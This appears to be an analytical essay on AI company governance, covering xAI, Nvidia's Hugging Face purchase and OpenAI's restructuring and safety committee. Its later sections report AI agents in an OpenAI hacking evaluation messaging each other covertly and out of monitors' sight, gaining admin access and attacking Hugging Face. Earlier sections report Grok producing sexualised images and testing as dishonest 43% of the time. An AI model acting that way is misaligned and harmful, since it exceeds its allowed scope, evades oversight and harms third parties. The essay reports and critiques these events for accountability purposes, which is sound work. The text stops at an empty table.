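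A safety commitment could matter to such a review if customers chose a developer because of it. The regulator would then ask whether the deal removed a cautious competitor, much as it asked about Pi's emotional intelligence. But it would consider only the effect on customers, and a safety commitment also protects people who never use the product.

The European Commission did not complete a review of the Inflection deal. Seven EU countries had asked for one, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to examine deals that fall below national thresholds. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority said the deal counted as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to intervene.

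In the United States, companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, but generally not before hiring staff or taking a non-exclusive licence. The authorities can still investigate afterwards. The press has reported that the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and the Department of Justice looked into Google's with Character.AI, in both cases to see whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid merger review.

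Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit*, argues that these deals often hollow out the company left behind and that the lack of review reduces safety. She gives no example of reduced safety, and the Character.AI case partly contradicts her, because the company's protections for children increased after the deal. She argues more persuasively that people who join a start-up for its mission now have to consider whether its founders will leave for a larger company without them. If that discourages committed people from joining, licence-and-hire deals could weaken safety commitments even at companies that never make such a deal.

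### xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk formed xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. Two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. When he announced xAI that July, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. This theory of what makes AI safe included no promise that outsiders could check.

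The company's legal form did include a promise to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder reports that Nevada law required an outside assessment and a published report every year. That is more disclosure than Delaware requires of a PBC.

Press accounts differ on how long xAI remained a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) still described it as one in May 2025, but MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* says the company gave up the status in May 2024, citing Nevada secretary of state records. CNBC, which obtained those records, reported that the status had ended by 9 May 2024. State filings are better evidence than a passing description in a news story, so xAI was a benefit corporation for about 14 months at most.

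xAI's benefit status ended more than ten months before the company merged with X and almost two years before SpaceX bought it, so no new owner was involved. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission, but he did not announce the change at xAI, and the public learned of it only in August 2025. Musk controlled xAI, so nobody independent could have stopped the change.

xAI's safety framework arrived late. As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and it said a revised version would follow within three months. It merged with X in March, missed its own deadline in May and released a new model, Grok 4, in July without a safety report. The finished framework and a report on Grok 4 both appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

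One test in xAI's framework was easy to pass. xAI said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a set of questions that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states as fact. Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time. Anyone who checked only whether xAI had published a framework and met its threshold would have counted this as a success.

A clearer failure followed at the end of 2025, when users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This broke xAI's own acceptable use policy, which already banned sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people and stayed in place throughout. X restricted the feature in January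 2026, after regulators in several countries demanded explanations or opened investigations.

The merger may have made this harder to stop. Grok had been available on X since late 2023, but from March 2025 the same company built the chatbot and moderated the site where its images spread. Musk had controlled both companies before the merger, though, so a separate X would probably not have acted faster.

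The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that three safety staff left in the weeks before the scandal over the images, and that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. These departures came months after the late framework and the missing report on Grok 4, so they cannot explain those lapses, but they may help explain why the company was so poorly prepared in December.

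SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, while several of the investigations were still open. Four of Musk's 11 co-founders had already left xAI, and press reports say the other seven were gone by the end of March. Musk said xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it. Few of the co-founders gave safety as a reason for leaving, though Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, said he would invest in AI safety research.

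SpaceX is not a benefit corporation, and it was preparing for a stock-market listing when it bought xAI. A listing lets outside shareholders sue over false statements, including statements about Grok, but they have no public-benefit purpose to enforce unless SpaceX, which Musk controls, decides to restore one.

All the main changes at xAI happened under one controlling owner. They are evidence that a founding commitment can disappear quickly without a change of control, especially when one person can remove it and few staff are there to defend it. Imprinting theory could still account for xAI's conduct, because Musk had promoted Grok from the start as less restricted than rival chatbots. On that view, xAI kept its founding habit of limiting Grok less, and its status as a benefit corporation never shaped its conduct.

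### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's founding commitment is to openness, which is different from safety and sometimes conflicts with it. Its site holds more than three million models, and outside researchers can download many of them to look for faults. But anyone can also download a model to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot then recall it. The site's own security also matters, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. If Nvidia keeps its promises about openness, that will be evidence that a commitment can survive a sale, but not that AI has become safer.

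Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face once turned down $500 million from Nvidia to protect its independence. In September 2026 it agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of this goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to Nvidia share awards for employees who join Nvidia, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. These awards could reduce the heavy first-year departures that Kim found at acquired start-ups. They would also give the people who run the platform a stake in Nvidia's success.

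Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made four promises about Hugging Face. He promised that the platform will stay open to the whole AI industry, that users will be able to upload and download the models they choose, and that it will support other companies' chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) traces these three promises to an 8-K that Nvidia filed with the American securities regulator to report significant events. Huang made the fourth on his personal X account, where he said that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on the platform or run models through it. Nvidia published the same promise on its company blog.

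None of these statements gives Hugging Face's users a contract they can enforce. Investors can sue over a filing that misleads them, but a promise that was sincere when Nvidia made it does not become fraudulent because the company later changes its mind. The FTC could treat a broken promise to users as deception, as it warned Facebook and WhatsApp in 2014. The sale agreement may contain stronger terms, but after closing they will restrain Nvidia only if someone independent can enforce them.

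Huang's resignation in November 2026 briefly put the promises in doubt. He left after reports of his relationship with a former executive whom American intelligence services suspected of passing information to Beijing. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* describes worries that a new leader might not share his enthusiasm for open models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company would keep fighting for open models whoever ran Nvidia. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He had been gone for 12 days, and nobody found out whether a successor would have kept his promises.

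Nvidia has an obvious reason to favour its own products, and a critic quoted by Fortune expects it to disadvantage competitors simply because of the "dynamics of ownership". But it also has a reason to hold back, because customers may leave a supplier once a rival controls it. Siegel Singh gives the example of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. When Meta made a licence-and-hire style deal with Scale in 2025, OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest customer, stopped buying from it. Hugging Face would be harder to abandon because millions of developers already keep their work there.

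The US Department of Justice could enforce the promises, which no outside body now does. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers* adds that they have also examined Nvidia's licence-and-hire deal with the chip company Groq and its purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep SchedMD's software open too. The reported questions are about competition, not safety, but they could cover equal access for rival chips, and a settlement could turn the promise of equal access into a court order. The department may also take no action.

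The deal had not closed as of 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that it still needed regulatory clearance and that Delangue said the upheaval at Nvidia had not derailed it.

*Inside the Suits* proposes checking, a year after the deal closes, whether users can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. That would catch an open breach, but it could miss Nvidia favouring its own models in search results or making its own chips the default. To detect either change, researchers would need to record the site's model rankings and chip options before Nvidia takes over.

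A year may also be too short to tell whether a promise will last. When Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 2018, it promised that the site would remain open and operate independently. That independence lasted about seven years, until GitHub's chief executive announced his departure in 2025 and Microsoft moved the business into its AI division without replacing him. The site was still open to programmers who used rival products.

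## OpenAI from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, has restructured twice without being acquired. In 2019 it moved its work into a company that could take investors' money, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. The main sentence of its mission has hardly changed since 2018, but the nonprofit now has less power over the company. Before the 2025 change, the nonprofit could direct everything the company did. Now it appoints the company's directors and can overrule the company on safety and security, and a few major decisions need its approval.

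### The documents from 2015 to 2025

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said they wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the certificate of incorporation, a copy of which OpenAI (2017) later sent to California's registry of charities, they defined its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The founders often spoke about the dangers of AI, but they left safety out of the purpose clause.

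OpenAI made its first detailed safety commitments in its Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and added that OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. In line with that idea, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if the rival was close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that developers racing through the last stage before AGI would have no time for precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, and suggested as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival would build AGI within two years.

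OpenAI alone judges whether a rival meets these conditions. It could doubt the rival's values or estimate the rival's chance of success at 45%, and no outsider could overrule it. The promise also has no effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A chief executive who believes that is unlikely to look for a rival to assist.

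The 2018 Charter also weakened the founders' 2015 promise to seek to open-source their technology. In it, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. This would count as a broken commitment under the 2015 wording, although a safety researcher might welcome it.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get everything above the caps. Investors accepted that the mission came before profit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and left it out of Microsoft's licence.

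| Date | Document | Stated purpose | On safety | On profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Launch announcement | Advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole | AI could do great damage if people build or use it incorrectly | No need for a financial return |
| December 2015 | Nonprofit's certificate | Fund AI technology that benefits the public | Nothing | No private gain |
| April 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Research to make AGI safe; help for a rival that is closer to it | Minimise conflicts of interest |
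| March 2019 | Terms of the capped-profit company | Same as the Charter | The Charter comes before profit | Capped returns, with the excess going to the nonprofit |
| 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | Same as the Charter | The nonprofit "may" support safe development | No private gain |
| October 2025 | PBC's certificate | Same as the Charter | Directors consider only the mission | Uncapped returns |

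### The mission lines in the tax filings

American charities also describe their mission in a public tax return each year, and OpenAI has reworded its description several times. In the return for 2016, it said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about openness in 2018. Later it said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it. In the return for 2022, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the return for 2024, filed in November 2025, OpenAI cut the description to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

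The removal of the word "safely" drew most of the attention. Ebrahim, the Tufts professor, and others took it as a sign that profit now came first. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's conduct since the restructuring, OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

That overstates what happened. OpenAI had used the word "safely" in this line only since the 2022 return, and the new sentence matches the mission in its 2018 Charter. It also matches the nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, quotes at length. The certificate, the legal statement of the nonprofit's purpose, still mentions safe development, but only as something the nonprofit may support. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) treats safe development as part of the mission.

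The same edit removed the phrase about financial return, which had been there from the start. That removal fits the company's restructuring better than the loss of "safely" does, because by November 2025 OpenAI had just given its investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. No investor had a vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

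Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept the offer, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his on a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

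People still disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even if they don't object to any particular product.

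The episode is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft's servers, and most of those who dismissed him lost their positions. Resource dependence theory would predict this outcome. The campaign group Public Citizen goes further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month.

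### The superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

This was one of the few numerical safety promises by an AI developer, but the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of it.

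Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research teams.

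Nobody outside the company could have enforced the promise. OpenAI had published no schedule for delivering the computing power and no record of how much the team received. The company's legal form did not change during those ten months, so restructuring did not end the promise. But the board changed partway through, and Sutskever lost his seat, where he might have defended his team's share.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

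On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The announcement gave the nonprofit no role in making AI safe. In January 2025 the press put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was between 9% and 19% of the company.

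The attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue to stop the plan because they supervise charities in those states. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published the plan, and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to value the deal. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating.

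Campaigners gave both officials legal arguments. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over AGI development was part of the nonprofit's purpose, so giving it up would violate the certificate of incorporation. On this argument, no price would have been high enough, because money for hospitals and schools can't replace control of an AGI developer.

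OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general for the decision. But ten days later, its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

The attorneys general probably had the most influence. Jennings says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta, and OpenAI could not easily close a deal that either of them was suing to block. Investors' pressure on OpenAI to restructure by a deadline also strengthened the attorneys general, because OpenAI needed their consent. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring, and the terms of a $40 billion round led by SoftBank allowed for a much smaller investment if OpenAI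 had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which gave OpenAI another reason to keep control from passing to a rival. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to block a hostile takeover. Powers that protect the mission from investors also protect the current directors and managers from being displaced by a rival.

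### The agreements with California and Delaware

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025, the same day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. Bonta and OpenAI had signed their memorandum the day before. Most of the commitments appear in both documents. Not For Private Gain matched the paragraphs, and the table below gives their numbers. Either attorney general can sue OpenAI over any of these commitments.

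| Commitment | Paragraph in California / Delaware | Who else can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them | 2 / 1 | The Foundation, by voting its Class N shares |
| The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | 3 / 2 | The Foundation, by refusing consent to a change |
| The PBC adopts the OpenAI Charter as its principles | 4 / 3 | Nobody |
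| The Foundation must approve a sale and other major steps | 7 / 5 | The Foundation |
| The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 / 6 | Large stockholders, including the Foundation |
| The SSC belongs to the Foundation and can approve or reject safety decisions | 9 / 7 | The Foundation, through its contract with the PBC |
| The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board | 10 / 8 | The Foundation, which appoints that board |
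| The SSC can halt a release | 11 / 9 | The Foundation |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources without charge | 13 / 11 | The Foundation, whose board has the last word |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | 14 / 12 | Nobody |
| The PBC publishes an annual report on its mission | 17 / 15 | Nobody |
| The attorneys general get notice before major changes | 19 / 17 | Nobody |

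On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The agreements do not define those issues precisely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that if the SSC may decide what counts as safety, there is almost no limit to the conditions it could impose on a release. If the company's managers decide, the rule could end up covering only technical tests. The rule also does not require caution, since a director who sincerely believes that a fast release would benefit humanity can vote for one.

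Only the Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors of the public benefit corporation. The memorandum with the California Attorney General protects the Foundation's control only while it keeps these shares, and leaves "the decision whether to relinquish" them to the Foundation's board. If the board decided to give them up, the Attorney General would receive 21 days' notice but would have no veto. To block the decision, he would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties to the charity.

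The PBC must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security, consistent with its practice before the recapitalisation. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it. In November 2025 the committee had four members: Zico Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Kolter, the chair, was the only member not on the PBC's board, but he may observe its meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get.

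The Foundation had a year to find a second nonprofit-only director. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

Delaware's summary commits the PBC to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's paragraph is weaker. It requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter commitment one of the key concessions they had won. Neither text supports much more than a claim that OpenAI ignored its own principles, although 80,000 Hours describes the Charter's promise to assist a rival as still binding. An attorney general would therefore struggle to make OpenAI stop work on a model because a competitor was ahead.

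OpenAI's annual report must be public and must "demonstrate" progress towards the mission. The agreement does not list what the report has to contain, so OpenAI could comply by describing its products and donations and leaving out its safety decisions.

OpenAI must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either the Foundation's or the PBC's headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. These terms matter more than the notice itself because they give the state time and money to prepare a lawsuit.

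Bonta also kept some leverage, because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. If OpenAI left out something important, he could reopen the question of whether the recapitalisation was lawful.

### Why a 26% stake does not mean lost control

The Foundation's right to choose directors comes from the Class N shares and would be the same if it held 5% or 50% of the equity. Press reports often confuse the two by treating the Foundation's equity stake as a measure of its control. Fortune, for example, published the claim that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" and controls only a 26% stake.

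The history of the nonprofit's stake also shows that equity is a poor guide to control. Before the recapitalisation, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and had complete control. Under the plan of December 2024, it would have held several times as much equity and had no control. The recapitalisation increased its share of the equity about thirteenfold, but nobody claims that its power grew by the same factor.

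The size of the Foundation's equity stake affects one of its powers, because its ordinary shares make it harder for the other stockholders to reach the two-thirds majority they need to remove a director. If later share sales diluted the Foundation from 26% to 10%, the other stockholders would need the votes of about three-quarters of the shares it doesn't hold, instead of nine-tenths.

In October 2025, the Foundation lost its power to manage the company directly. Before then, it could have ordered the company to change its prices, lobbying or choice of partners. It can now influence those decisions only by appointing different directors, who may not agree with it.

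### The critics' case

Critics doubt that directors will use the Foundation's powers against a company they also run. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards, so they can outvote the other two, Christiano and Kolter, on everything. The Attorney General's remedy is a yearly training course on directors' duties, given by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course can teach directors which duty applies at which meeting, but it cannot stop what they want for the company from influencing their decisions at the Foundation.

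Some directors have business interests too. A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that works with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. These shareholdings make it less reassuring that the board judges its own members' independence, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

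The critics' other main complaint concerns the profit caps, which were supposed to send any enormous gains from AGI to the public. OpenAI has never disclosed the caps in full, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up. In an invented example, the nonprofit might have had a right to 2% of the company's value up to $1 trillion and everything above that.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
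|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | about $320 billion | about $340 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, and much worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders thought an AGI developer might. The Foundation's warrant would narrow the gap by an amount OpenAI has not disclosed. The Foundation also gave up its exclusive right to govern AGI, which Microsoft can now commercialise under a licence that runs to 2032. Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss", because OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for an AGI that the nonprofit would govern.

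### The defenders' case

OpenAI says its new structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It says it deliberately chose overlapping boards so that the mission and the business advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the PBC's meetings know what the company is planning.

Defenders also point out that the PBC's charter and an agreement with a state government now give the mission priority. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions that ensure OpenAI will prioritise safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Jennings has said she is "not shy" about going to court.

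The old company's operating agreement already put the mission first in every decision, including those that had nothing to do with safety, as Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general in May 2025. Now two public officials, who own no shares in OpenAI and don't depend on its servers, can sue over specific clauses. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors had far more formal power, but nobody outside the company to back them up.

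The Foundation is also much richer now. The New York Times, in an article quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put its assets at $167 billion. That money could pay for AI safety research, but the amount depends on the value of the company the Foundation is supposed to restrain.

Whitmer thinks the outcome is certainly better than the December 2024 plan, harder to call a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been. The agreements will face a harder test if OpenAI lists its shares, because investors may ask for a say over directors, which the Foundation would have to refuse. Altman told reporters when the deal closed that a listing was "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

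### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing a similar case in a state court. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that he had donated $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were* (2026) reports about $44 million. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use them for their intended purpose. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching that trust by building a for-profit business and of unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

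Musk first asked California's Attorney General for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name. The Attorney General refused, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his rights as a donor.

At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had failed to get his way at OpenAI and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Jurors heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's early years and Altman's dismissal in 2023. On 18 May they took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021.

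The verdict form told jurors to stop once they had reached that conclusion, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, a defence listed in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

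No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI kept its founding promise. The case shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a promise that weakens gradually. In 2019 the nonprofit still had complete control and a claim on all profits above the caps, so a donor who sued then would have had little damage to show. The plan that would have removed both came in December 2024, more than three years after the date the jury set for Musk's knowledge. The attorneys general are better placed now, because a specific clause with a deadline makes it easier to tell when a breach has occurred.

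Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. An appeal normally has to wait until the court has resolved the whole case, and Musk's remaining claims concern competition. He and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power and by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and that in July 2026 she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. A settlement would probably leave the question about the founding mission unanswered.

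## OpenAI's safety controls in use since October 2025

Musk's trial did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promise, but it produced the best evidence so far of how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers. Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which was a much harder test of those powers.

### The committee's two formal delays

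Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes the restructuring but accepts this testimony, which it quotes from the court transcript, as evidence that the committee can make the company wait.

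The testimony doesn't show how the committee's powers have worked since the restructuring. The committee got its authority in September 2024, and outsiders don't know when the two delays happened, so both could have come before October 2025. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because managers may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that had little effect on the company.

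In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune's examples range from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. A remit that broad would also include overseeing how OpenAI tests unreleased models on its own computers. OpenAI may read its contract with the committee more narrowly, which is why Not For Private Gain wants the company to publish the wording.

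### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, taking internal credentials and copying some of the company's private code. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems.

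Not For Private Gain pieced together a timeline from OpenAI's technical report, press coverage, and an investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents on separate tasks sent each other messages | A team noticed that month but missed the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Responders traced it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
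| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired the server, wiping the agents' message board as a side effect |
| 7 July | Agents found another way to communicate at about this time | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Staff had still not linked it to OpenAI's models |
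| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June or kept it suspended after the crash on 4 July. They also ran it without the company's automated monitors, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI had published a post in March about using monitoring on its internal coding agents, but it later acknowledged that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

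Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The dates support this, although the warning signs must have looked less serious in June than they do now. The group also suggests that the company may have broken its duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. This is harder to establish, because that duty binds the PBC's directors, and the responders who let the test continue were staff. The attack doesn't show what the directors considered, or even that they knew about the test.

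Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, and neither company has OpenAI's structure. Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to an outside supplier's configuration errors and calls OpenAI's incident the most serious. It says only OpenAI noticed the problem early and then dealt with it inadequately.

### The committee's part in the incident

OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. It has not publicly established whether the committee knew about the agents' messages in May, the warning in June or the decision to resume testing in July. If the committee knew and did nothing, it failed to use its powers, but if managers never told it, the weakness lies in how information reaches the committee. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had also complained about the information they received.

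The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote in a letter of 31 July that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Another group of members of Congress, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to publish its logs. By 2 September, Congress had sent 23 questions and received a partial answer, according to The Next Web (2026). Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not explained what became of the stolen credentials and data. He also wrote that its reply was "silent" on whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee this would not happen again.

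European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The Next Web considers it unsettled whether this requirement applies to the model behind the attack, because OpenAI says the model was internal and never placed on the market. Rules written for products may therefore not cover accidents that happen before release. American legislators have proposed a broader power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes as bipartisan. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had taken dangerous actions its developer did not intend. It was still in committee in early September.

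### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two published safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is the company's own policy for the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

| Point | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
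|---|---|---|
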